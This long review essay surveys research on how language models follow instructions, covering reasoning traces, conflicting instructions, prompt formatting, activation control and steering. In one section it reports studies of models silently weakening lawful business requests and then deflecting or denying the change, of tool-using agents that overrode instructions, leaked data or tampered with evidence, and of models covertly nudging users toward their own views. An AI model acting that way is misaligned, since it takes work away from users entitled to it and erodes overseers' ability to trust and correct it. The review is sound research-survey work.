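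Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, found a similar gap with IFEval, a widely used set of checkable instructions. Qwen3-14B followed 38% of the instructions in its traces and 90% in its answers, while Qwen3-1.7B followed 34% and 70%. The larger model was much better at following instructions in its answers, but only slightly better in its traces. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports the same gap in closed frontier models.

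### Does learning to reason make models less obedient?

Reasoning models also have trouble following instructions about their answers. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built MathIF, a test of 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three checkable instructions, such as to answer in Chinese, use exactly three bullet points or finish with a set phrase. The best of 23 models, Qwen3-14B, followed all the instructions on only 50.7% of the problems.

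The instructions also made most models worse at mathematics. Accuracy fell from 71% to 64% for Qwen3-14B, and from 53% to 32% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces.

Training for reasoning seems to be part of the cause. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics in three ways: by imitating long traces, by reinforcement learning, and by both in sequence. Its average mathematical accuracy rose from 14% to between 23% and 33%, but the share of problems on which it followed every instruction fell from an already low 16% to between 8% and 10%. When the reinforcement learning included a small reward for using the markers around the trace, compliance recovered to 14.5%, although the same reward didn't improve compliance in the versions of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics.

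Compliance also fell as traces grew longer. Fu and colleagues suggest that a long trace puts too much distance between the instruction and the answer, which fits the theoretical result that a prompt's influence can fade as a model writes. To test this, they added the word "Wait" at the end of the trace and then repeated the instruction. The share of cases in which Qwen3-32B followed all its instructions rose from 44% to 59%, but its accuracy dropped from 70% to 64%, and the accuracy of Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B dropped from 52% to 30%. The position of an instruction evidently matters, but an ordinary user can't insert text into the middle of a model's output.

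The problem extends beyond mathematics. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models on general instructions and found that explicit reasoning can make models significantly worse at following them.

Reasoning can also help a model follow instructions. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, compared Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on and off, which keeps the weights the same. Thinking improved compliance with instructions that take planning, such as those about overall counts and structure, but worsened it for instructions about exact local form. Much of the harm came from changes in answer length, but some remained when Senthil Kumar compared answers of equal length. A model can plausibly use a trace to plan an answer's structure, but a trace is less obviously useful for following an instruction to leave out commas.

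### Telling a model not to reason

In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of telling models not to reason. They used six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and switched off the separate thinking mode, or set it to the minimum for Gemini. They compared responses with and without the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning."

A model can of course still reason in its ordinary answer. Lei and colleagues had GPT-5.5 decide whether the text before the final answer contained an actual step of inference, as opposed to a restatement of the question or a phrase like "The answer is". Its decisions agreed with those of human annotators 98.8% of the time. The instruction reduced visible inference for every type of question, but by very different amounts:

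| Type of question | Visible inference without the instruction | Visible inference with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended (mathematics) | 99.7% | 62.0% |

In one example, Qwen3-32B was told not to reason and given a problem about a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. Asked whether the area is 50, it followed the instruction and wrote only "yes". Asked for the area, it reasoned anyway, using Pythagoras' theorem to find a width of 5 and a length of 10, then multiplying them. The problem is equally hard in both cases, so the form of the question must have made the difference.

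The instruction also lowered accuracy on open-ended questions by about 15 percentage points in the five models whose thinking mode was fully off, but accuracy on yes-or-no questions barely changed. Lei and colleagues tried a stronger method on four of the models. They wrote the start of the answer ("The answer is", followed by an open box) and let the model continue, and accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 84% to 33%.

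Models appear to break the instruction to leave out their working mostly where the working helps them get the answer right. That wouldn't explain a failure to leave out commas when told to. Lei and colleagues measured only visible text, so their results don't show how much computation in the activations led to a bare "yes".

### Ordering a particular kind of inference

Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Compliance versus Sensibility*, tested instructions that, unlike those above, specify a method. They told models to use deduction (applying general rules to reach a conclusion that is certain), induction (inferring a general rule from examples) or abduction (looking for the most plausible explanation of an observation).

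Each problem suited deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning. In the deductive problems, the model had to decide whether a claim follows from a list of premises. In the inductive ones, it had to give the next number in a sequence. In the abductive ones, it was given the beginning and end of a story and had to choose which of two events was more likely to link them. A fourth set contained real claims to verify, which people had labelled by the type of reasoning they require. The prompt cast the model as a logician, explained the type of reasoning it had to use and outlined the steps. That type didn't always suit the problem.

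The eight models included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Tan and colleagues judged the reasoning that the models wrote in their responses, and ran the two Qwen3 models with thinking off. A general failure to apply instructions to reasoning traces therefore can't explain poor compliance here.

When the instruction demanded a type of reasoning that didn't suit the problem, the models used the suitable type more than twice as often as they followed the instruction (43.5% of all cases against 18.6%). In 5.7% of cases, they used a type that fitted neither the problem nor the instruction. In the remaining 32%, the instruction suited the problem and the models followed it.

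Compliance ranged from 39% for OLMo3-7B to 65% for Llama-3.1-8B. Even the 39% overstates how much the model followed instructions, because about a third of the instructions suited the problem anyway. A model that ignored every instruction and always reasoned suitably would score about 33%. Larger models weren't reliably more compliant, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama complied less than the 8-billion one.

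#### How far to trust the judge

No simple program can recognise abduction, so Tan and colleagues had GPT-5.1 classify each piece of reasoning by type. They used Gemini 3 Flash instead when GPT-5.1 was the model under test. To check these judges, two people labelled 360 responses and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-5.1 agreed with the human labels in 89% of cases and Gemini in 88%.

The judge's 11% error rate is too small to overturn the main finding if the errors are random. If a wrong label is equally likely to be either of the other two types, errors would move about 2.4 points from the 43.5% to the 18.6%, and about one point the other way. They matter much more for the smallest category. On the same assumption, errors alone would put about 7% of responses in the "neither" group, more than the 5.7% that Tan and colleagues found, so the models may hardly ever use a type of reasoning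 that fits neither the problem nor the instruction.

Systematic errors would be more serious. A judge might rely on the wording of the reasoning and overestimate compliance, or guess the type from the subject matter and underestimate it. Tan and colleagues give an example that could have caused the first error. They told Llama-3.3-70B to use abduction on a problem that asked whether Missoula is in Montana. The response began with the aim of finding "the most probable and simplest hypothesis", but took its answer from a premise that lists Missoula among Montana's cities. The judge correctly labelled this as deduction, despite the vocabulary.

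#### When ignoring the instruction is the better choice

Llama seems to have had no other sensible way to handle Missoula. When a premise states the answer, there is nothing left to explain, and an abductive argument would only make a certain conclusion look doubtful.

The accuracy figures support this for strict logic. On the deductive problems, Gemini 3 Flash got 87% right when it used deduction against instructions and 42% when it obeyed and used something else. Qwen3-32B got 81% and 53%. The models may have obeyed more often on harder problems, so these comparisons don't establish that obeying lowered accuracy. The advantage was much smaller on the real claims, where several models did slightly better when they obeyed.

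Overriding an unsuitable method can therefore be good judgement, at least if the user mainly wants the right answer. But some users want the method itself. A teacher may need an example of induction, or a researcher may want to compare two approaches on the same problem. For them, a correct answer reached another way is a failure, which they could easily miss if the response uses the requested method's vocabulary.

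An instruction can also change the results without producing the method it names. OLMo3.1-32B chose the right event in 76% of the stories when told to answer directly, 59% when told to use abduction and 33% when told to use deduction. Guessing between two events would give 50%, so many of the responses to the deduction prompt probably didn't choose either event in the required form.

### Unable to comply, or never trained to?

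Models might break rules in their traces because they can't follow those rules while working on a problem, or because training never rewarded them for complying. Kwon and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, noting that developers reward reasoning models for correct final answers and pay little attention to the traces. Puerto and colleagues also think low compliance in traces is to be expected for this reason.

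Chen and colleagues noticed a habit in Phi-4-reasoning-plus that also fits this explanation. In its traces, the model repeatedly checks whether its final answer will have the required format. In training, a correct answer earns a reward only if a program can find it in the output, so attention to format makes a reward more likely. There is no comparable reward for starting a trace with a set sentence.

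There is good evidence that transformers aren't inherently unable to follow rules about their reasoning. The same models follow the same rules much more often in their answers than in their traces, and DeepSeek-R1 always followed the language rule in its traces. Kwon and colleagues also raised GPT-OSS-20B's compliance in traces from 11% to 27% by fine-tuning it. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* that a more targeted method raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 13% to 97% on the same test.

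Missing rewards may not fully explain poor compliance. Compliance gets worse as problems get harder, and several of the interventions that improved it made the answers less accurate. Following the instruction seems to conflict with solving the problem, and that conflict would persist to some degree even if training rewarded both.

The distinction matters a great deal to developers, who can change the training, but less to someone writing a prompt. If a model hasn't learned to apply instructions to its reasoning trace, rewording the instruction probably won't help, as Kwon and colleagues found when they tried it.

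Even perfect compliance wouldn't show how the model reasons. A trace in capitals can come from much the same computation as one in lower case. A word limit is more likely to change the process, because a model that writes fewer steps has fewer to build on. An instruction to use deduction specifies the method, but a model could still reach an answer by association and then write a deductive argument for it. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when it added two numbers one way and then described carrying the one. An instruction can also affect the activations of a model that doesn't follow it, and Tan and colleagues found signs of this in the open models.

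## Experiments in which an instruction competes with other influences

An instruction can work in one prompt and fail in another because it is only one of several influences on the next token. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested models on conflicting instructions, first on their own and then inside realistic text, which included a developer prompt of about 200 words and a page of saved notes. OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the developer's instruction over the conflicting one in 76% to 85% of cases when the instructions appeared on their own. This fell to between 46% and 70% when the same instructions appeared inside the realistic text.

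An example with made-up numbers, in which influences add up more neatly than they do in practice, shows how this can happen. A model gives every possible next token a score, and each extra point multiplies a token's probability, relative to the others, by about 2.7. Suppose an instruction to answer "USA" adds 4 points to that word, while each earlier answer of "EU" in the conversation adds 1.5 points to "EU". If we ignore all other words, "USA" leads by one point after two such answers, with a probability of 73%, and trails by half a point after three, with a probability of 38%. If the software always picks the most likely token, the third "EU" answer switches the model from always complying to never complying, even though the instruction still adds 4 points.

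An instruction sometimes competes with the obvious answer to a question. If a prompt asks for the capital of France and forbids the word "Paris", the question makes the forbidden word likely. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested such bans on 2,500 prompts. On average, violations were more common when the rest of the prompt made the forbidden word more likely, though individual prompts varied widely.

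An instruction can also compete with another instruction, and the labels that mark who is speaking don't reliably determine which one the model follows. In the realistic text used in *Position, Role or Label?*, models followed the later instruction more than half the time in 25 of the 26 combinations of model and thinking mode. Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Control Illusion* that appeals to authority, expertise or consensus influenced models more than the difference between a system prompt and a user's message did.

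### Examples that contradict the instruction

Pretraining makes models good at continuing patterns, so a pattern in the conversation competes strongly with an instruction. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) measures how strongly. In one of its conversations, the user asks the model to answer every question with "USA", but the researchers fill in the model's next answers themselves, always with "EU". The user then asks a new question, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and the model has to answer on its own.

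Camassa and Shiller varied the number of contrary answers from 1 to 50 and ran each of 13 models 420 times per instruction. Some instructions were to give a fixed phrase, like "USA". Others were to do a task, such as translating each question into Russian when the earlier answers were French translations, or writing code in JavaScript when the earlier answers were in Python. The table shows six of the models. The switching point is the smallest number of contrary answers at which compliance was 50% or lower.

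| Model | Compliance, fixed phrases | Switching point, fixed phrases | Compliance, tasks | Switching point, tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | none up to 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |

Across all 13 models, compliance averaged 27% for fixed phrases and 43% for tasks. For fixed phrases, a single contrary answer lowered four models' compliance to 50% or less. General ability doesn't explain the differences between models, since compliance on fixed phrases had no significant correlation with scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Camassa and Shiller can't explain why Llama 3.3 did so well, though they suggest that Meta may have emphasized system prompts more in training. Training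 clearly affects compliance, since across successive versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, training on preferred responses raised compliance on tasks from 4% to 22%. The reinforcement learning that followed added nothing.

All the models except two versions of Llama complied more often when told to do a task than when told to give a fixed phrase. A task makes the model engage with the question but also makes its answers more varied, so the researchers tested the two factors separately in three models. When the task was to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", which requires reading the question but produces one-word answers, compliance was 43%, close to the 39% for "USA". When the task was to write a few sentences about a random animal or place, regardless of the question, compliance was 57% for animals and 69% for places. Camassa and Shiller conclude that varied answers make models more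 likely to keep following the instruction, perhaps because repeated one-word answers make the pattern easier to copy. This held for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3 27B, but Llama 3.3 complied more often with one-word answers than with varied ones.

Continuing the pattern is not obviously a mistake, since a user who sees 20 answers in French and never objects may have wanted French all along. Camassa and Shiller therefore added a warning to the "USA" instruction, saying that they had written the earlier answers and that the model should take care to follow the instruction once it could answer freely. Compliance rose by 4 to 40 percentage points in five of six models, but fell from 100% to 52% in Llama 3.3. They attribute the drop to noise, as they ran only 15 trials per setting, but a model that nearly always complies would be very unlikely to fail half the time by chance. The warning also names the competing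 answer, which might partly explain the drop.

Reasoning before answering helped more, raising compliance on fixed phrases from 17% to 64% in GPT-5.2 and from 2% to 68% in Hermes-4. (The table's 10% for GPT-5.2 comes from the paper's main results, which don't match its comparison of reasoning modes.) But the answer didn't always follow the reasoning. In one trace, Hermes-4's reasoning discusses the conflict between Russian and French at length and concludes that the user probably meant French, and the model answers in French. In another, the reasoning labels the earlier "EU" answers as mistakes and concludes that from now on "every answer should be 'USA'", but the model then answers "EU".

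Asking a model whether it will follow an instruction is a poor way to find out. Camassa and Shiller asked models to predict this just before the final question, and 83.5% of the predictions were correct, but always predicting that the model would follow the pattern would have been correct about 73% of the time. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction in 14% of cases but followed it in 93%. Asking for a prediction also changed compliance, which fell from 41% to 14% in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and rose from 10% to 33% in GPT-5.2.

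### Wording and layout

Formatting can affect the answer even when nothing in the prompt contradicts the instruction. The best-known evidence is from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They changed only the formatting of the prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, for instance by writing "PASSAGE" for "Passage" or replacing a colon with a line break. The instruction, the worked examples and their order stayed the same.

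For each task, Sclar and colleagues tried ten prompt formats and subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning didn't eliminate these differences. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so changing the format could reverse which of two models did better.

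These models are now old, and part of the effect may have come from the scoring. Sclar and colleagues mostly checked whether the correct option had the highest probability among the valid ones, rather than reading what the model would have written. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such methods exaggerate sensitivity, because a model may be about to give the correct answer in another form. They tested seven newer models on six benchmarks, each with 12 differently worded prompts. They scored the results both with conventional methods and by having Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether the written answer meant the same as the correct one.

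On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between rankings under different prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Two findings count against the possibility that the judge produced this stability by accepting almost any answer. On MATH, where conventional scoring could recognise equivalent expressions, its results were about as stable as the judge's, and human annotators closely agreed with the judge.

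Hua and colleagues make a good case that wording has little effect on average accuracy. It has more effect on individual answers, since gains and losses can cancel out in an average. When people checked 50 questions from each benchmark, they found that 27% were answered correctly under some of the 12 prompts and incorrectly under others. On GPQA the figure was 48%, probably in part because models guess more on hard questions.

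Rigid scoring also measures whether a model answers in the required format, which developers care about. If a program expects the letter "B" and the model writes a paragraph explaining why the second option is right, the model has answered correctly but failed to do what the developer needed.

Current models seem to handle changes of style fairly well, as long as the request is complete. *SynthDCB* (2026) tested nine models on device-control tasks with eight styles of instruction. Direct instructions worked best, and irrelevant asides made little difference compared with an ordinary conversational style. Performance fell sharply only when the instructions left details implicit. For OpenAI's Astra, success on the first attempt fell from about 81% with a standard template to 45% with implicit details. This differs from the problem Sclar and colleagues found, because a prompt with missing details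 no longer has the same meaning.

An instruction about style can also lower the quality of a model's answers. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tested a rule typical of legal departments, to avoid definitive claims and use words such as "may" and "could". The quality of the answers fell by about 26% in both a Llama and a Qwen model. A rule to use plain language caused larger losses, but some of those were intended, since technical answers lose detail when they avoid all jargon.

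### The model's own judgement

Training also gives models preferences about content, and these can compete with an instruction. In the experiments with contrary answers, models followed an instruction to say "I love being helpful" 32% of the time and an instruction to say "I hate being helpful" 18% of the time. Across this pair and a similar one about whether the earth is round or flat, Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the agreeable or true version 87% of the time and with the other version 6% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the instruction's content, because Camassa and Shiller swapped the instruction and the pattern, so a disagreeable instruction always competed with an agreeable pattern. The model's preference then worked both against the instruction and in favor of the pattern.

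In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) looked for the same kind of conflict in office work. AlShikh gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful requests from 12 areas of business, for a total of 2,175 runs. The requests included drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, writing an HR policy and updating an internal programming interface. A model could object if it kept its suggestions clearly separate from the draft. A response counted as a silent override if the model weakened or altered the instructions without flagging the change.

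Claude Opus 5.5 silently overrode 42.8% of the 145 requests and Claude Fable 5.2 overrode 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, and the highest rates among them were 13.8% for Gemini 4 Neon and 12.4% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The Claude models' rate was highest on legal requests, at 71%, compared with 20% for the other models. On HR requests, the rates were 67% and 5%. The requests covered 12 areas, so the figures for single areas rest on few cases, but the overall gap is far too large to be chance.

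The author may have a commercial interest in these results. Waseem AlShikh is the name of a co-founder of Writer, which sells AI models and services to businesses. If this is the same person, which seems likely given the subject, the test comes from a competitor of Anthropic, whose models did worst. The results may still be right, but deciding whether a draft "weakens" a request takes judgement, so a replication by a disinterested group would help.

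AlShikh also challenged the Claude models about 65 of the overrides, over four turns each. In 75% of cases the model admitted that it had substituted its own judgement, while in 20% it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats. These admissions are weak evidence of what caused the overrides, because models can describe their own workings inaccurately and AlShikh had already suggested the explanation when challenging them.

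In *Investigating Alignment Conflicts in Tool-Calling Enabled LLMs*, agents processed confidential documents in 128 scenarios, some with content that set public welfare against the agents' instructions. Open models with safety training overrode their instructions up to 47.7% of the time, and some leaked data or tampered with evidence. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that, when giving advice, every model tested pulled users who disagreed with it towards its own position without saying so, and pushed more than four times harder on moral questions than on public policy. When the task was to argue, the same models could argue convincingly for positions they didn't hold, so the framing of a request affects how much the model's own position influences its response.

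In other settings, models follow the instruction when they arguably shouldn't. *Pander Score* (2026) found that all 18 models it tested accepted doubtful assumptions in an instruction, even though they would dispute the same assumptions in conversation. For example, if a doctor has misread a patient's symptoms and asks for a report supporting discharge, the model may write the report without mentioning the problem. Scores ranged from +12 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to +84 for Grok-4-1-fast, with higher scores meaning more deference. A single obedience score would be misleading, since a developer might want more compliance with negotiated terms and less with a mistaken diagnosis.

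### Instructions to ask before answering

Models also tend strongly to answer whatever they receive. Gupta tested this in *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models* with 400 prompts that were underspecified, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical. A model over-complied if it gave a substantive answer when it should have asked for clarification, declined or deferred. Gupta ran four models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic with two system prompts, one of which told them to ask for clarification.

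The four models over-complied in 58% to 98.8% of cases, and the instruction to ask for clarification reduced this only in GPT-4.1-mini. The rates come from a rule-based classifier, so they depend on how well its rules recognise such a request, but a revised analysis with more human checking confirmed that over-compliance was common.

The revision also withdrew a finding. Claude Haiku 4.5 had seemed to respond to ambiguous prompts with a cascade of refusals, but the cascade occurred only because Gupta had sent the prompts one after another in the same conversation. It disappeared when each prompt had its own session. The mistake shows how earlier turns can change a model's response to a later one. It is also a reason for some caution about the result for the clarification instruction, which comes from the original runs.

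Newer agents have trouble with this kind of instruction too. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, the instructions that models violated most included those about when to ask for clarification, the content and format of replies, and which procedures to follow. In 30.6% of failed attempts, the agent did the task correctly and gave an acceptable final response but broke an instruction. These rates can't be taken as typical, because *MultiVerse* deliberately adds instructions to tasks that a reference model could otherwise solve.

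### From answers to internal computation

Experiments that change one thing in a prompt and count the answers are good evidence about what affects a model's output. If compliance falls as contrary answers accumulate, the contrary answers caused the fall. But different processes in the model could produce the same answer. A model told to answer "USA" might answer "EU" because it had retained almost nothing of the instruction by then, because it represented the instruction well but gave more weight to the pattern of contrary answers, or because it treated that pattern as a sign that the user had changed their mind.

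Compliance is just as ambiguous, because Camassa and Shiller's main results use the most likely token at each step, so a one-word answer with a probability of 51% counts the same as one with 99%. Two models with perfect compliance could therefore differ greatly in how close they are to switching to a different answer. Camassa and Shiller suggest that attention heads that copy repeated text outweigh the instruction when answers are short, but they take this mechanism from other researchers' work and didn't examine any activations.

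Written reasoning doesn't settle the question either, as the trace containing a decision to answer "USA" shows. Measurements of activations suggest that a model can disobey an instruction even when the instruction is represented in its activations. *Who is In Charge?* found that a model reliably encoded a conflict between instructions early in its processing, even when its output didn't follow their order of priority.

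## Measurements inside the model, and comparisons with activation steering

Researchers can check whether an instruction affects a model's activations by naming a concept in the instruction and then looking for that concept in the activations. They can also change the activations directly and compare the results with those of the instruction.

### Finding a concept in the activations

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models can control their own activations when told to. The test needs a vector for each concept. To get one for aquariums, Lindsey gave a model the request "Tell me about aquariums" and recorded the running vector at one layer, just before the reply. Lindsey did the same for 100 other words, such as "desks" and "laughter", and subtracted their average:

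v = h(aquariums) − average of h over the 100 other words

The subtraction removes whatever all such requests have in common, so that the remainder mostly represents aquariums. To measure how strongly the concept is present at some later position, Lindsey computed the cosine similarity between v and the activations h at that position:

cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (|h| |v|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For v = (3, 4), the activation vector (4, 3) gives 24/25, or 0.96, and (4, −3) gives 0. Lindsey also measured the match with vectors for unrelated words, as a baseline.

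Lindsey recorded the activations at the point where the model was about to describe aquariums, so the vector may partly represent an intention to talk about them. Lindsey acknowledges that such vectors may have meanings for the model besides the intended one.

### Thinking about one thing while writing another

Lindsey asked nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word. In one example, when Opus 4.1 was told to think about aquariums, its representation of them at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model was strong, particularly on certain tokens. When it was told not to think about them, the representation was weaker but still slightly above the baseline. Every model showed the same basic pattern.

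Both prompts contain the word, so its presence alone can't explain the difference. Lindsey also tried prompts that used the word in positive or negative phrases without telling the model to think about it, and the difference shrank or disappeared. A conditional promise ("If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded") worked about as well as the direct instruction.

In Opus 4 and 4.1, the representation faded to the baseline by the final layer, so it had effectively no influence on the text. A prompt can therefore change a model's internal computation without leaving any sign in the output.

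Lindsey suggests a mechanism, which the experiment didn't test. Some attention heads probably take in a little from all earlier tokens, so any word in the prompt leaves a trace at later positions. That would explain why a trace of aquariums remains even when the prompt says "don't think about aquariums". The model may also compute how much attention a word or sentence deserves and store the result in that text's keys, which determine how well the text matches later queries. For example, if the instruction to think raised a word's raw attention score by 2, its share of attention would grow from 1% to about 7%. Lindsey suspects that models learned this to handle requests to talk about a topic, and that "think about" uses the same mechanism.

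### Strength, timing and layer

In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) repeated the copying task with 25 open models from seven families, ranging from 4 billion to 744 billion parameters. They used a similar concept vector but measured the raw projection onto it, which also depends on the activation vector's length.

All the models could strengthen their representation of a concept when told to, and nearly all could vary its strength. When the prompt said to think about bread "at intensity" 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4, the representation of bread generally grew with the number. The wording "think intensely" worked well in some models but not in others. Models could also control when in a sentence they thought about the concept. They did this most reliably when told to think about it only at the end, and instructions to think about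 it only at the beginning or middle had weaker but still significant effects.

No model could confine a concept to a particular layer, even when the prompt named the layer and gave the total number of layers. Kowalski and colleagues note that instructed control works best in the deeper half of a network, and that a layer can't affect the layers before it, which may make this kind of targeting difficult for any transformer.

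When models were told not to think about a concept, its representation fell to its ordinary level in most of them but stayed slightly stronger in some. It stayed slightly above the baseline in all of Lindsey's models, but the studies use different baselines. Lindsey compared the concept with unrelated ones, whereas Kowalski and colleagues compared it with the same concept when the prompt gave no instruction about it. When models were told to think about the concept, its representation was strongest on punctuation and words such as "the". Any excess that remained when they were told not to think about it was also strongest there. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that copying these tokens takes less of a model's capacity, which leaves room for an unrelated concept.

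They also combined six measures into a score from 0 to 1, which ranged from 0.059 to 0.538 across models and didn't rise with model size. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the oldest and smallest models, scored highest, while two GPT-OSS models scored among the lowest. Llama 3.1 8B was also the most compliant model when Tan and colleagues demanded a particular type of reasoning, but one model ranking first on both is weak evidence that the two results are connected. In two OLMo models, the score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in pretraining to about 0.38 by the end of it, and rose little in later training. No stage explicitly trained the models to control their activations.

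In a test closer to the question of reasoning, Kowalski and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to think about an unrelated concept while factoring polynomials. The concept stayed elevated in the model's activations, although the result for the hardest problems was uncertain. Accuracy fell from 96% on the easiest of five difficulty levels to 11% on the hardest, but it was indistinguishable from accuracy without the instruction. The instruction apparently added the concept to the activations while the factoring went on much as before. An instruction to factor by a particular method would have to change the factoring itself, which is much harder.

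"Thinking about bread" may also be the wrong description. To follow the instruction, a model has to keep track of its task, including that bread is an extra topic and that the requested intensity is 3. The bread vector might be picking up this record instead. A model told not to think about bread may store something like "avoid bread" in a direction that barely overlaps with the bread vector, so a low reading wouldn't mean that bread had gone from the activations. The copying experiments can't distinguish these possibilities. The instruction did change the activations in a graded and repeatable way, but a model can record what it has been asked to think about without reasoning any differently.

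### Directions without names

An instruction to think about bread names its target, but in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested activation directions that the prompt doesn't name. They borrowed the method from neurofeedback, in which people watch a live reading of their own brain activity and try to change it.

The prompt gave a Llama or Qwen model a series of labelled sentences about moral or immoral behaviour. To compute each label, the researchers averaged the model's own activations over the sentence's tokens, projected the average onto a chosen direction and converted the result to 0 or 1. One direction was the best for telling moral sentences from immoral ones. The others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much of the variation in the activations they account for. Most of these have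 no clear meaning.

The models learned to predict the labels of new sentences, and their accuracy improved with more examples. They did best on the moral direction, followed by the highest-ranked components. They could also write new sentences that produced the activations for a requested label, again doing better on the moral direction and the high-ranked components. But their control was imprecise, and prompts aimed at other directions usually affected a high-ranked component more than prompts aimed at the component itself. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can report and control only a small subset of the directions in their activations.

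However, a model can write a suitable sentence without access to its activations. If the examples labelled 1 are all about kindness, it can write another sentence about kindness, which will shift its activations towards that label. When the researchers supplied the sentence, the models could still shift their activations towards the requested label, but much less.

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) report in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* that Aoki and colleagues (2026) objected on these grounds and found no reliable control when models repeated a fixed sentence without labelled examples. Baldelli and colleagues tested the objection by having one model write sentences while the score came from another model's activations. They used 42 measures, most of them chosen to have no obvious relation to the meaning of the text, and scaled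 the scores so that 98% of ordinary sentences fall within a range of 100 points.

When models wrote their own sentences and saw a score after each, Gemma-4-31B moved its scores 24 points in the requested direction over 20 turns, and Qwen3.5-27B moved its scores 11. Three other models stayed within one point of zero. But Gemma and Qwen moved the scores of other models by similar amounts, so their success isn't evidence that they had special access to their own activations.

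In another experiment, each model had to repeat a fixed sentence, so it could change the score only by processing the same words differently. Seven of the ten models showed no control over the score. Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B scored up to two points higher when trying to raise the score than when trying to lower it. Explaining how the score was computed rarely helped.

These results are more consistent with the copying experiments than they may seem. A prompt can strengthen a concept that has a name because the name itself produces activations that later positions can use, while a score provides no such activations. A prompt can therefore influence the parts of the computation that correspond to words, but much of what happens in the activations has no everyday name, and even describing it explicitly seems to give a model little control over it.

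### Steering with a vector

Activation steering doesn't depend on the model's response to an instruction. The simplest version collects activations from texts that have some property and from texts that don't, then subtracts one average from the other:

v = average of h with the property − average of h without it

While the model runs, software replaces the activations h at a chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

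where α sets the strength. If the activations average (5, 1) in formal replies and (2, 1) in informal ones, the vector for formality is (3, 0). With α = 0.5, the software adds (1.5, 0) at every token.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this and other steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. The model had to answer an ordinary request while working in a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model gave each reply separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, answering the request and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which gives low scores more weight and is zero if any of them is zero, so a model couldn't do well by just repeating "Golden Gate Bridge".

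Prompting came first overall, followed by fine-tuning. The table shows the scores for steering at layer 20, which *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) lists alongside newer results. ReFT-r1, a method Wu and colleagues developed, uses training to make the steering vector work better. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into many candidate concepts, only a few of which are active at a time.

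| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Trained vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Difference between averages | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Prompting also scored well below the maximum of 2. The low scores for simple vectors are more surprising, because the difference between averages was among the best methods when Wu and colleagues tested how well each one detects a concept in existing text. Apparently, a vector that detects a concept well can still be poor at producing it.

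Part of the gap came from how Wu and colleagues applied the methods. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found in *Steering LLMs?* that sparse autoencoders come close to the LoRA score when researchers select and label the candidate concepts more carefully. That is a large improvement, but LoRA itself scored lower than prompting.

### Broad requests and exact ones

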